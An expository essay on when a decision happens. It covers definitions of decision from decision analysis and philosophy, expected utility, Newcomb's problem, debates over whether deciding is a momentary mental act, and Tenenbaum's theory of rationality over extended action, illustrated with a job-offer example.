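# When and how a decision is made: decision theory in the physical world

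## What is a decision, and when does decision theory say it happens?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. An agent here is anything that can weigh options and act, usually a person. A decision theorist scores each option and recommends the one with the highest score. People who use the theory seldom ask how long choosing takes or when it ends, and for most purposes they don't need to. But brains and machines take time to choose, and even in an ordinary case, the question of when a choice happens has several answers.

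Suppose a woman spends a week considering a job offer, comparing the pay, the commute and the people. On Tuesday she concludes that the new job is better than her current one, but at dinner she still talks about the choice as open. On Wednesday night she makes up her mind to take the job. On Thursday she emails her acceptance, and on Friday she signs the contract. When did she decide?

The weighing is deliberation, which goes on until she settles the matter. On Tuesday she reaches a judgement, a belief about which option is better. A judgement can leave the matter open, since many people believe they should leave a job and then stay in it for years. From Wednesday night she has an intention, which means she is settled on doing something. The email is the first act that carries the intention out. Commitment is harder to date. It is the point after which further evidence or thought would no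 longer change her choice, so whether she has passed it depends on how she would have responded to things that never happened. If a large raise from her current employer on Thursday morning would have kept her there, then she was not yet committed on Wednesday night, however sure she felt.

### Four candidates for the day

No definition of "decision" is generally accepted. In *What is a decision?*, Powell (2026), who spent a career on the mathematics of decisions, finds this astonishing and lists five senses now in use. Samuel Eilon noticed in 1969 that most books on management and decision theory never define the term. He relied on the philosopher Harald Ofstad's definition, that to decide is to judge what one ought to do after deliberating on the alternatives. This definition places the decision on Tuesday, when the person judges that she should leave. But it also implies that she has decided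 to leave even if she never does, which sounds wrong.

Many philosophers would say she decided on Wednesday. The summary on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, describes making a decision as a way of forming an intention, at least other things equal, and adds that decisions seem to be mental actions. Alfred Mele holds that they are momentary ones. On this view, Thursday's email carries out a decision she has already made. She would still have decided even if a storm had cut off her internet on Thursday.

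Decision analysts, who apply decision theory to help firms and governments with large choices, place the decision at the point of action. Ronald Howard, described as a founder of the field in *Engineering Good Decisions* (Matheson, 2026), defined a decision in 1966 as "an irrevocable allocation of resources". *Foundations of Decision Analysis*, a later textbook by Howard and Ali Abbas, adds that there must be at least two alternatives and deliberately excludes mere intentions. In their view, someone who resolves to diet has not made a decision until she sits at the table and does not order her usual dessert. By their test, a decision has been made once changing one's mind would mean losing something. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) gives the practical reason for this strictness, which is that the value of the best alternative is only potential until somebody acts.

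Applied to the job offer, the test could give either Thursday or Friday. Howard and Abbas's example is pressing "send" on an angry email of resignation, which suggests Thursday, since withdrawing after that would damage her reputation. Parnell and Bresnick (2013), who adopt Howard's definition in *Introduction to Decision Analysis*, say that a company decides to buy something when it signs a binding contract, which suggests Friday. But they grant that the company can still change its mind and pay a cancellation fee. So "irrevocable" means something like "can't be undone without some loss", which is a matter of degree, rather than "impossible to undo". Read literally, the definition also implies that she was deciding all week, because she can't get back the evenings she spent on the question. Howard and Abbas accept this, saying that a person who is thinking about a holiday has already decided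 to spend the time.

Powell objects instead that Howard's definition leaves no room for planning. A navigation program works out a route and revises it when the traffic changes, but on Howard's definition it has not made a decision. Powell prefers to define a decision as information that the agent controls, which someone may or may not put into effect later. On that definition, the decision was probably made earlier, on Wednesday.

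The computer scientist Jan Bergstra, in *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (2018), describes deciding as an event that yields an outcome in storable form, such as a text, which other agents then act on because of the decider's role. Nothing that stays in the woman's head is enough. Thursday's email seems to qualify, because it is a written yes to a question and the new employer will draw up a contract based on it. So does Friday's signature, since Bergstra's *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (2012) counts signing the contract for a car as taking a decision. Bergstra also allows a decision to fill an interval and consist of several acts, so "from Thursday to Friday" might be an acceptable answer too.

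This precise definition excludes much of what people usually call deciding. Bergstra counts picking an item from a menu as choosing, not deciding, and most of the research literature on decisions is about something other than decisions in this sense. Under this definition, a driver who brakes at a red light has not decided to brake, and animals never decide anything. Software agents can work well without making decisions. Bergstra concedes that the definition is exotic.

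Ofstad, Howard and Bergstra could agree on every event in the woman's week and still disagree about which one to call the decision, because they use the word for different purposes. The day starts to matter when somebody wants to assess the decision. Parnell and Bresnick, like other decision analysts, separate a good decision from a good outcome. They call a decision good if it fits the agent's preferences, alternatives and view of the uncertainties, even if it turns out badly. But her view of the uncertainties can change during the week. Suppose that on Thursday afternoon, after sending the email, she reads that the new firm has lost its largest customer, and on Friday she signs anyway. She decided well and had bad luck if she decided on Wednesday, but she may have decided badly if she decided on Friday.

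### The standard model

Decision theorists mostly get by without naming a day. Their standard model goes back to Leonard Savage's work of 1954, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lays it out in detail. States are the features of the world that the agent cannot control and is unsure about. Outcomes are the good or bad things that she cares about. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Probabilities measure how likely she takes each state to be, and utilities measure how much she values each outcome. For the job offer, with two states and invented utilities, the table might look like this:

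| | New firm prospers | New firm cuts staff |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 100 | 20 |
| Decline | 60 | 60 |

The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities in its row, each weighted by the probability of its state:

EU(A) = Σ P(s) × u(A, s)

The sum runs over the states s, and u(A, s) is the utility of the outcome that A has in state s. If she thinks the firm has a 0.8 chance of prospering, accepting scores 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 and declining scores 60. If she thinks the chance is 0.4, accepting scores only 52, so she should stay where she is. The two options score the same at 0.5.

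The utilities are less arbitrary than they look. Giving 60 to staying, halfway between 20 and 100, means that she would be indifferent between staying and a lottery with an even chance of the best and the worst result. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used such lotteries to measure utility. Savage then proved that if someone's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, a theorist can represent her as maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. The axioms require, for instance, that she can rank any two acts and that her rankings never run in a circle. The theorem concerns the pattern of her preferences and doesn't require her to calculate expected utilities.

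The formula has no term for time. Savage's acts are functions rather than events, and they include some that nobody could perform, such as one that assigns "miserable wet stroll" to both rain and dry weather. If good news about the firm on Tuesday raises her probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the ranking of the options flips, but nothing in the formula changes on Wednesday night, when she goes from ranking the job higher to being set on taking it. Which day her preference dates from depends on what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists think of it as a judgement that explains what people choose. On the "revealed preference" view, which is popular among economists, preferences merely represent how people choose or would choose, and an observer has little evidence of hers until she sends the email.

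A decision tree shows the same model with time running from left to right. A square marks a point where the agent chooses, and a circle marks a point where chance determines what happens next. The probabilities on the branches leaving a circle add up to one. To solve the tree, an analyst starts at the right-hand tips, replaces each circle with the weighted average of what follows it, and keeps the best branch at each square. The woman's tree has one square with two branches, one ending at 60 and the other leading to a circle worth 84.

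Larger trees have dates on them. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, include the case of a company with asbestos insulation in its plant, a hypothetical firm modelled on a real one. The tree starts with a square for 1967, when the company can leave the insulation alone, repair it or replace it. Circles then represent the results of medical research, the next government standard and the workers' exposure, and a second square represents 1972, when the company may redesign the plant. Leaving the insulation alone had the highest expected financial value, 104 million dollars against 102.5 million for repair, but also the highest expected toll, 0.143 deaths among 2,000 workers for each year of exposure. Management replaced all the insulation. The tree puts five years between the two decisions but gives neither any duration, although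 the first involved interviews with toxicologists, warnings from lawyers and a presentation to management.

The woman's tree could represent further thinking with a third branch, asking for another week, which would lead to a circle for what she might learn and then to a new square. This adds a decision to the tree, but each decision, including the one to ask for the week, still happens at a single point in time.

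For decision theorists' purposes, this does little harm. Their theory is normative. It concerns which preferences are consistent with each other and which option those preferences support, and that question has an answer whether she spends a second or a month on it. In a company, the tree also puts options and uncertainties on paper, where colleagues can argue about them. Howard and Matheson complain that people confuse decision analysis with its trees, when most of the effort goes into finding the right problem and interpreting the results. It causes trouble when the date of the choice affects which option is best.

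### Newcomb's problem

The best-known puzzle of this kind comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque one that holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone, or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this.

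| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory recommends the option whose performance would be the best news. It weights each outcome by P(s | A), the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. Suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever way people choose, and that utility rises in step with dollars. Then:

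- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 dollars
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars

This result requires a predictor only slightly better than chance. The two options tie when the predictor is right 50.05 per cent of the time, and any higher accuracy favours taking one box. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a book of essays on the puzzle, Gallow uses a predictor who is right only 60 per cent of the time. On the usual reading, the evidential advice is still to take one box.

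Causal decision theory recommends the option whose effects are best in expectation. Taking a box cannot change the past forecast, so a causal theorist uses the unconditional probability P(s), which is the same for both acts. If p is the probability that the million is there, taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000p dollars, and taking both has an expected value of 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars. Taking both is better by 1,000 dollars whatever p is.

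This can look like a familiar piece of bad reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses as its opening example. A student argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. The states in a decision table have to be independent of the acts, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires, and passing is not independent of studying. The disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about whether this independence should be causal or evidential. The choice does not causally affect what is in the opaque box, but it is excellent evidence of what is there, since people who take one box nearly always find the million.

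One-boxers point out that they mostly leave with a million dollars, while two-boxers mostly leave with a thousand. Causal theorists answer that the puzzle rewards irrationality, and that every one-boxer would have been 1,000 dollars richer for taking both boxes. Neither side has persuaded the other. The puzzle doesn't require a superhuman predictor. A voter who goes to the polls gains evidence that like-minded people are going too, although she doesn't cause them to go. José Luis Bermúdez, one of the contributors Gallow discusses, doubts that the two theories disagree about such everyday cases, arguing that by the time people choose, they can have gathered all the available evidence about the prediction, and the act itself adds nothing to it.

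Causal theorists can grant that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem would do well to train herself to be disposed to take one box, because that disposition would lead to the favorable forecast. They still hold that once the boxes are on the table, taking both is the rational act. The disposition and the act are therefore assessed at different times. The overview *Causal decision theories* (2016) describes how a causal theorist assesses the act: she imagines the universe as it will be at the moment of the physical act, changes only that act, and runs the laws of physics forward. Everything before that moment stays fixed, so she needs to know which moment to use.

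Suppose the woman with the job offer faces Newcomb's problem over the same days. She forms her intention on Wednesday night, and she acts on it on Thursday. Overnight, a predictor reads her intention with 99 per cent accuracy and puts 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if it predicts that she will take only that box. Decision theorists dispute whether the option to assess is the act or the forming of the intention. If it is Thursday's act, causal decision theory favours taking both boxes by 1,000 dollars, because the money is already in place. If it is Wednesday's forming of an intention, her choice helps to cause the prediction, and causal theory gives an expected 990,000 dollars for one box and 11,000 for two, the same as evidential theory.

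## Is deciding a momentary mental act?

In the last version of Newcomb's problem above, the predictor reads an intention that the woman forms on Wednesday night. Philosophers who date her decision to that night hold that forming the intention is the decision. Mele (2003), in *Deciding*, argues that it is also a momentary mental action. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, counts Harry Frankfurt, Robert Kane and John Searle among those who agree. Mele, in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, calls an intention to act now, such as to click "save", proximal, and an intention to act later, such as to fly to Brussels in three days, distal. The woman's intention is distal, since she will not email her acceptance until Thursday.

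The view separates deciding from the deliberation before it. The woman could deliberate all week and reach no decision, so deliberating can't be the same as deciding, even if it leads to a decision. Deciding also differs from coming to believe that one will do something. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, imagines neuroscientists who implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and announce that they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer believes them and so predicts the walk. But to walk intentionally, the volunteer still has to decide to walk, and will do so because of a reason in favour of walking, not because of evidence that the walk will happen. Similarly, the woman could be certain on Monday that she will take the job, because a friend who knows her well has said so, and still not have decided to take it.

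Mele treats deciding to take a job as momentary because the intention to take it arises in the act itself, so the deciding does not start before the intention does. If deciding took ten minutes and produced an intention only at the end, a person would spend most of that time deciding to take the job without yet intending to. Mele would call those minutes deliberation. A momentary act may still take a little time. Shepherd, in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, explains that on Mele's account someone who decides consciously is aware of the act throughout the brief time it takes.

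If deciding is an action, it differs from the many cases in which people come to have an intention passively. Someone who drives home by the same road every night intends to turn left at the church, but she doesn't decide to, because the question never comes up. Even when the question does come up, a judgement about what to do can produce an intention by default if the person has no opposing motivation. Suppose that Tuesday's judgement gradually wore down the woman's doubts about the job offer until, by Wednesday night, she was set on leaving. Then she acquired her intention passively so, oddly, she never decided to take the job, although she went on to sign the contract.

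Part of the case for treating deciding as a distinct act is how it feels. *Conative Phenomenology* describes a man who hesitates over a slice of Bolivian cake and then decides to try it. According to the paper, his deciding is instantaneous and cannot be broken down into anything else in his stream of consciousness. But Mele felt no urge, intention or decision to flex when he took part in an experiment like those of the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, which asked him to flex a wrist at will and report when he first felt one. He silently said "now!" before each flex and reported the time of that instead.

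Peter Carruthers goes further and denies that anyone ever decides consciously. He argues that people have no direct access to their own beliefs and intentions, and have to interpret themselves much as they interpret others. People certainly misreport their reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked participants which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Participants chose the pair on the right by almost four to one, but never mentioned its position when explaining their choice. Shepherd replies that someone can be wrong about why they decided and still be aware of deciding. A father may give his daughter the last ice cream sandwich because of a bias he doesn't know he has, and say that she deserved it most, but he can still be aware of deciding to give it to her. Shepherd claims only that Carruthers's argument fails, and leaves open whether anyone decides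 consciously.

### Why would anyone need to choose?

Richard Holton also thinks that choosing is an act, and tries to explain what it is for. The lecture notes Holton (2009), in *Free Will V*, prepared for students divide the usual route to action into four stages:

1. Deliberating: considering the options, their likely consequences, and one's own desires and plans.
2. Deciding that: judging that a certain action is best, which produces a belief.
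3. Deciding to: settling on doing it, which produces an intention.
4. Acting: carrying out the intention and fitting other plans around it.

The woman reaches stage two on Tuesday and stage three on Wednesday, but stage three looks either empty or harmful. Some philosophers think that judging an action best already brings with it the intention to act, which leaves choice no role. Others treat the judgment and the intention as separate, but then choosing seems harmful, because if she already knows which option is best, an extra step only gives her a chance to get it wrong.

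Holton answers that people often never complete stage two, because working out which option is best takes a great deal of thought and they run out of time. Several options look good, and they can't tell which, if any, is best. They then have to end their deliberation by choosing what to do without judging what is best. They can't go by their own ranking, because they don't have one, and they can't just take whatever is good enough, because more than one option may be. Holton's paper *The Act of Choice* adds that once the question of what to do has arisen, a choice is typically both necessary and sufficient for them to start acting.

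Holton distinguishes choosing from merely picking, such as taking one of many identical tins off a shelf. On his account, people merely pick when they know that their method is no better than random. When they choose, they don't know whether their method is reliable. It can be, as with fire-fighters and neonatal nurses, who make good choices without knowing how they do it. The judgement about which option is best often comes after the choice. In Holton's reading of the stockings experiment, people were drawn to the right-most pair and inferred from their own choice that it must be the best.

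Holton doesn't insist that choice always comes strictly before judgement. More often, he thinks, an option appeals to someone, she imagines acting on it, and her judgement shifts. That shift strengthens or weakens her original choice, which changes her judgement again. He concedes that it might then be vague when she makes the choice and forms the intention, but he can still defend the view that choosing is an act.

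The philosopher Tillmann Vierkant agrees that people do something when they choose, but thinks Holton has misidentified what they do. One of Holton's examples is a fireman who sees nothing alarming about a small house fire but has a strong feeling that he must get out, and leaves minutes before the house collapses. Vierkant points out that this man isn't picking arbitrarily, even from his own point of view, because he is following a hunch he can feel. Vierkant adds that if no option seemed better than the others, choosing would be as easy as throwing dice, whereas Holton says it takes time, concentration and effort.

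According to Vierkant, the effort in deciding goes into keeping one's mind on the question, holding back while the evaluation is still uncertain, and refusing to reopen the matter afterwards. He calls these managerial acts, a term he takes from Hieronymi. People do them on purpose to help their minds reach a conclusion, as when someone goes to a library or rehearses an argument.

This explains well why choosing can be exhausting. But the woman may not be managing her mind at all, since she spends the week thinking about jobs and not about her own thoughts. Vierkant recognises this difficulty and turns to research on how minds monitor their own uncertainty. Even if that research resolves it, the managing is spread over several evenings. Becoming set on the job is a further event, and on this account she doesn't do it intentionally.

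### Controlling a moment

Shepherd raises a more general difficulty for the view that deciding is an act. In game four of the 1987 NBA Finals, Magic Johnson had an open shot with six seconds left. He decided not to take it, and four seconds later he made a hook shot from much closer. When he took the hook shot, he already intended to take it, and he controlled the shot by matching his movements to that intention. No comparable intention guided his decision not to shoot. Before deciding, he intended at most to decide what to do. If he had intended to decide not to shoot, he would have had little left to decide.

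Shepherd borrows Jenann Ismael's image of someone trying to follow the path her own footsteps make in the sand. She can't stray from the path, but it can't guide her either.

Saying that the agent acts on her strongest preference doesn't help much. As Franz Dietrich and Christian List note, deliberating can change preferences, for instance when she pictures an option and notices a feature she had overlooked. A general desire to do what is best gives her no guidance until she has worked out what that is. Hugh McCann proposes that when people decide, they intend to decide exactly as they do. But that intention arrives together with the decision, so it's hard to see how they could use it to control the decision.

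One response is to deny that deciding is an action. Galen Strawson holds that most decisions are "really just reflex", although a rational kind of reflex. Wayne Wu suggests that people control their deliberation, and that deciding is only its automatic culmination. On these views, something still happens to the woman on Wednesday night, perhaps at a precise moment, but it isn't something she does. *Receptivity and the Will* (2009) takes a middle position, on which the will is receptive rather than active. For example, someone who trusts is in a way passive but keeps some control.

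In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes had already described deliberation without an act of deciding. He treats it as a succession of appetites and aversions, hopes and fears, that lasts until the person either does the thing or gives it up. He defines the will as the last appetite before the act. Since animals also have alternating appetites, he concludes that they deliberate and have wills too. In another passage, which Holton quotes, he compares a man to a scale and the things that attract or repel him to the weights.

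Hobbes's definition moves the woman's decision from Wednesday night to Thursday. He says that someone who once had a "will" to do a thing, but did not do it, had only an inclination. On Wednesday night, therefore, she has only an inclination, and her will is the appetite she has on Thursday as she presses "send". Nobody could have identified that appetite as her will by examining it alone, because it is her will only if it is the last appetite before the act.

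Shepherd wants to keep the idea that deciding is a momentary act, and his solution starts from an example of Randolph Clarke's. Sue is dancing to the Grateful Dead and swivels her hips. She intended to dance but had no plan to swivel. She still swivels intentionally, because her intention to dance organises practised movements while she attends to the music and the other dancers. Shepherd thinks deliberation is a similar skill. The intention to decide what to do sets off practised mental operations, such as imagining and comparing, and the last of these is forming an intention. While the woman is attending to a plan, or to a reason for it, she recognises a sign that it is time to adopt that plan. Her intention to decide then produces an intention to carry it out. The new intention gets its content from what she has just recognised, so no earlier intention had to specify that content.

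He also challenges Strawson to explain why the final step of deliberation should not be intentional. Strawson already allows that people do much of their deliberating intentionally, as when they drag their wandering minds back to the subject.

One possible reason is that deciding resembles arithmetic. Someone multiplying 17 by 23 does the calculation intentionally, but she doesn't arrive at 391 at will. Shepherd can reply that people, by contrast, can decide on demand. When time is running out, an agent can stop thinking and settle on something. This is good evidence that she has some control over when she decides, but it doesn't show that she controls what she decides. On Shepherd's account, what she decides depends on which plan strikes her as the one to adopt, and this seems hardly more up to her than the product of 17 and 23.

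The comparison with dancing is also imperfect, because a hip swivel lasts long enough for Sue to adjust it as she goes. E. J. Coffman observes that an intention can trigger a momentary act but can't guide it to completion. Shepherd identifies a kind of control people have, but they exercise most of it before the moment of decision, and Wu could accept nearly all of it.

In *Aspects of Agency*, a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Derk Pereboom imagines an agent whose moral reasons for an act exactly balance her prudential reasons against it. If her beliefs and desires give each decision a probability of one half, nothing about her seems to settle which one occurs. Mele answers that she settles it by deciding. Pereboom doubts that this is enough. He is criticizing a theory of free will on which some decisions are undetermined and only events can be causes, and in this case no earlier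 event settles the outcome. If earlier events did determine her decision, something about her could settle it, but it would be in place before she decided.

### Deciding intentionally

Philosophers who agree that people decide intentionally disagree about what makes deciding intentional. A common principle is that nobody does something intentionally without intending to do it. Mele (2021), in *Deciding: how special is it?*, argues that ordinary decisions are counterexamples. The woman intentionally decides to take the job, but she never intended or tried to decide to take it. She only tried to decide what to do. Mele also thinks deciding may be the only source of counterexamples to the weaker principle that some relevant intention is at work whenever someone acts intentionally.

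Coffman argues that every decision has a suitable intention behind it. On his account, people decide whether to do something only if they feel unsettled about it just beforehand, and they can be unsettled between two options only if they already intend to do one or the other. Mele had described a man called Al, who decides at 11:59 a.m. to toss a coin at noon, never reopens the question, and yet makes a further decision about it. Coffman replies that this case is impossible because Al is not unsettled about whether to toss the coin.

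The intention Coffman has in mind can be very simple. Someone who wants one piece of fruit sees an apple and a banana, finds herself intending to eat one of them, and decides on the banana without having to think about deciding. Coffman's account can therefore cover toddlers, who seem to decide what to eat even though children typically acquire the concept of a decision between the ages of four and six. A toddler without that concept can't intend to decide what to do, as Shepherd's account requires, so Shepherd's account needs an amendment like Coffman's if toddlers are to count as making decisions. *Deciding Under a Description* (Heeney 2024) challenges the broader assumption that a prior attitude of this sort makes deciding intentional.

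In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle rejects the theory that a bodily movement is voluntary because a "volition", an inner act of willing, causes it. He points out that nobody reports when they performed a volition or how difficult it was, and nobody knows how long one takes. He then asks whether volitions are themselves voluntary. If they are, each one needs an earlier volition to make it so, without end. If they aren't, it is hard to see how they could make the movement voluntary.

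Holton escapes the regress by denying that every act involves a choice. People do many things automatically, and they don't usually choose to choose. Mele can give a similar reply, because he thinks people often act on intentions they acquired without deciding. Ryle himself accepted that people sometimes make up their minds, and denied only that every voluntary act results from something like this. Ryle's question about timing is harder to answer. The woman can say that she made up her mind on Wednesday night, but probably not at what minute. Sergio Tenenbaum rejects momentary choice altogether.

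### Deciding without intending

If deciding to do something is forming an intention to do it, then people can't decide to do something without intending to do it. In 2016, McGuire tested whether ordinary speakers agree. In his story, the chairman of a company wants higher profits but doesn't want higher carbon dioxide emissions. He hears that a new program will increase both, and he orders it to go ahead. Participants were more inclined to agree that he decided to increase emissions than that he intended to.

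Nolte, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Without Intending*, ran five further experiments on American adults, recruited online. They first asked 209 people to rate both statements about the chairman from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Among those who saw "decided" first, the average was 5.87 for "decided" and 3.63 for "intended". With the order reversed, the averages were 5.43 and 4.28. The other four experiments asked for a selection or a yes-or-no answer:

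| Task | Participants | "Decided" | "Intended" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between deciding (or intending) to cause the damage and merely knowing of it | 104 | 12 | 7 |
| Select every description that applies | 106 | 61 | 14 |
| Select what he decided and intended, with "start the program" also listed | 105 | 43 | 23 |
| Answer yes or no about one of five new stories | 261 | 191 | 124 |

In one of the new stories, Mike takes a slower road to see the sunset, knowing it will make him late for a work dinner. Of 53 people, 45 said he decided to arrive late, and 26 said he intended to.

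Nolte and colleagues conclude that "deciding" and "intending" are not synonyms in ordinary English. Their results support this, but how differently people use the two words depends heavily on the question. When participants could say that the chairman merely knew about the damage, 91 of 104 denied both that he decided to cause it and that he intended to. The difference also concerns side effects that someone foresees and accepts. When they asked about starting the program, which was the chairman's aim, 98 of 105 people said that he decided to and 98 said that he intended to. Mele could therefore say that the chairman performed a single act, forming an intention to start the program, and that some speakers are willing to describe this act by a side effect he foresaw. None of the experiments asked people when the chairman or Mike decided.

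## Can an agent act for reasons without a moment of choice?

Philosophers who treat deciding as a momentary mental act place it between thinking about what to do and doing it. In one passage, Aristotle seems to put nothing between the two. A man reasons that he needs a covering, that a cloak is a covering, and that he should make what he needs. He concludes that he should make a cloak, and Aristotle says that this conclusion "is an action".

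Nobody makes a cloak just by thinking that he should, but Price (2016), in *Choice and Action in Aristotle*, argues that Aristotle counts the man as starting to make the cloak once he draws the conclusion. By then he no longer wonders whether to make it. He still has to work out what to do first, but that is part of making a cloak, just as the sewing is. Price imagines calling on a friend who looks up from some drawings and truthfully says that he is making a cloak in a new style, though he hasn't started on the cloth.

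On this reading, choice still exists, but as the first part of the action rather than an event before it. Something such as sudden paralysis can stop the reasoning from leading to action, but otherwise no further step is needed between them. The woman with the job offer would begin taking the job on Wednesday night, when she stops treating the question as open, and her email on Thursday would continue that action.

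Aristotle also allows people to act for reasons without choosing. He reserves "choice" (*prohairesis*) for a desire that results from deliberation, and Price takes this to exclude anything done on the spur of the moment. A soldier who stands his ground in a sudden alarm acts intentionally, and for the reason that it is noble, but he hasn't chosen to. This is a fairly modest point, since Mele too thinks that people often act on intentions they never decided on. Lengthy actions that someone has thought about are harder to explain without a moment of choice.

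### Baking with the radio on

In *Precis of rational powers in action*, Sergio Tenenbaum (2023) builds a theory of rationality on such actions, which he calls the extended theory of rationality. It concerns instrumental rationality, which means pursuing one's ends effectively, whatever they are. Decision theory, as he understands it, starts from preferences and ends with a choice, and both are momentary states of mind. His own theory starts and ends with actions in progress. For example, someone is making batter because she is making a cake. The theory requires her to pursue sufficient means to her end and not to pursue ends that she knows to be incompatible.

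One of his complaints is that decision theorists can't get from a rational choice to a rational action. Someone who prefers an apple to a pear still has to go and get the apple. If she climbs an electric fence to reach it and predictably loses her sense of taste, she has acted irrationally, although she chose the right fruit. A decision theorist could answer that climbing the fence should have been a separate option in the decision table, but there are a great many ways to pick up an apple, and nobody lists them all.

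It is often unclear when an action such as making an omelette begins or ends. Most people would say a cook starts when she breaks the first egg. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, thinks this is somewhat arbitrary, and that a theory of rationality should count her as already making the omelette when she walks to the fridge. Haase (2023), in *Tenenbaum on Instrumental Reason and the End of Procrastination*, objects to putting the conclusion of the cook's reasoning so early, and argues that with something like building a house, the reasoning concludes only when the builder completes the action.

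Tenenbaum's main example is a woman baking a cake. She turns on the oven, checks on the cat, whips the eggs, listens to the radio and measures the flour. Checking on the cat does nothing for the cake, but she is still baking while she does it. Baking also limits what she can do in these gaps, so if a friend asks for help moving house, she has to say no. Her end is indeterminate, because nothing settles exactly how tasty the cake must be or how late it can be ready.

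Suppose she is enjoying the radio. Listening for another millisecond will make no difference to the cake, so she prefers to do it. A millisecond later, the same is true. If she always acts on this preference, the eggs turn to mush and she never bakes the cake. But she can't identify the millisecond at which she went wrong, because stopping one millisecond earlier would not have saved the cake.

Tenenbaum concludes that someone who wants to bake a cake is permitted to turn off the radio at any moment, even though she would rather listen. She is required to do so often enough to get the cake baked, but there is no particular moment at which she has to. She can therefore be rational at every moment and still be irrational over the afternoon as a whole. She also can't maximise, because there is no best combination of cake and radio, so she can only aim for enough of each.

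He makes the same point about a skydiver. The guide opens the door of the plane and gives her some time to collect herself. She has to jump before the plane turns back for other customers, but no theory of rationality could specify the instant when she must start to bend her legs.

Still, the skydiver jumps at some instant, and a sensible baker turns off the radio at some instant. Mele could say that each decides just then. Tenenbaum's argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what rationality requires, not what happens in their minds. If the argument works, it shows that someone can have a good reason to do something without having a reason to do it at the particular moment she does.

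### The last safe moment

One objection is that there must be a last moment when she can turn off the radio and still bake an acceptable cake. A perfect maximiser of expected utility would turn it off exactly then.

She wouldn't even need to know where the limit is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cake is worth 100 to her, each minute of radio is worth 1, and the minute starting t minutes from now has a probability of t/1000 of being the one that spoils the cake. The expected loss from listening through that minute is then 100 × t/1000 = t/10, so listening is worth it for only about ten minutes. On this calculation, each extra millisecond carries an expected loss that is too small to notice but grows as she keeps listening.

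Tenenbaum replies with a puzzle from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A woman wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock, at first too weak to feel. Each time she agrees to raise the setting permanently, she receives $100,000. She can barely tell any setting from the next, so it always seems worth going up one more. But at the highest settings she would be in agony, and would gladly give back all the money to return to the start.

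Her preferences run in a circle, which Savage's axioms forbid, so a decision theorist could call them irrational. But she only wants money and to avoid pain, as most people do. Quinn thought calling her irrational was "too hard on the self-torturer", and Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, agrees.

Suppose instead that the theorist names a last permissible setting, say 40. Tenenbaum then imagines someone whose bad back already hurts as much as setting 40 would. A company makes her a one-time offer of 100,000 dollars to test a cosmetic that will raise her pain to the level of setting 41. She can't feel the difference, and she would love a new kitchen, so surely she may accept. But if going from 40 to 41 is a bad bargain for the woman with the device, it should also be a bad bargain for the woman with the bad back, assuming, as The Brains Blog's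 *Rational Powers in Action III* specifies, that the two are equally rich and have the same preferences. Tenenbaum can treat the cases differently because only a series of offers threatens the goal of living a relatively pain-free life.

A decision theorist can accept that the patient should refuse the money. This is less absurd than it sounds, because taking it would be only a tiny mistake. Near the best stopping point, one more step lowers expected utility very little. In the radio example, listening for eleven minutes instead of ten lowers the baker's total expected utility from 105 to 104.95.

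This defence depends on the 100 and the 1. Tenenbaum denies that a rational person must have an exact rate at which she would trade cake for radio, or money for pain. He thinks a theory of instrumental rationality should let people care about whatever they like, even if they care about it only roughly. If he is right, the calculation lacks the numbers it needs. If people do have such rates, or ought to, there is a last worthwhile minute and the baker can miss it.

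### Judging an action before it is over

Mayr (2023), in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, doubts that Tenenbaum's main principle can guide anyone. Mayr gives the example of wanting to read *War and Peace* on a beach holiday. At each moment the principle permits both reading and swimming, so it seems to impose no constraint. Tenenbaum answers that the only guidance to give is "read it often enough". Similarly, being permitted to watch either of two films doesn't help someone choose between them.

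Mayr's more serious objection concerns Tenenbaum's example of an author who starts a book, wastes his first days watching football, then adopts a better routine and finishes the book. In Tenenbaum's view, the author was never irrational in his pursuit of the book, since he did write it, and not by luck. Mayr replies that while the author was watching football, he had no idea whether he would find a routine that worked, so he could tell only in hindsight whether he had been following the principle. Decision theorists can use this objection because they assess a choice by what the agent believed when making it. They can say that the author chose badly in those first days even though he finished the book.

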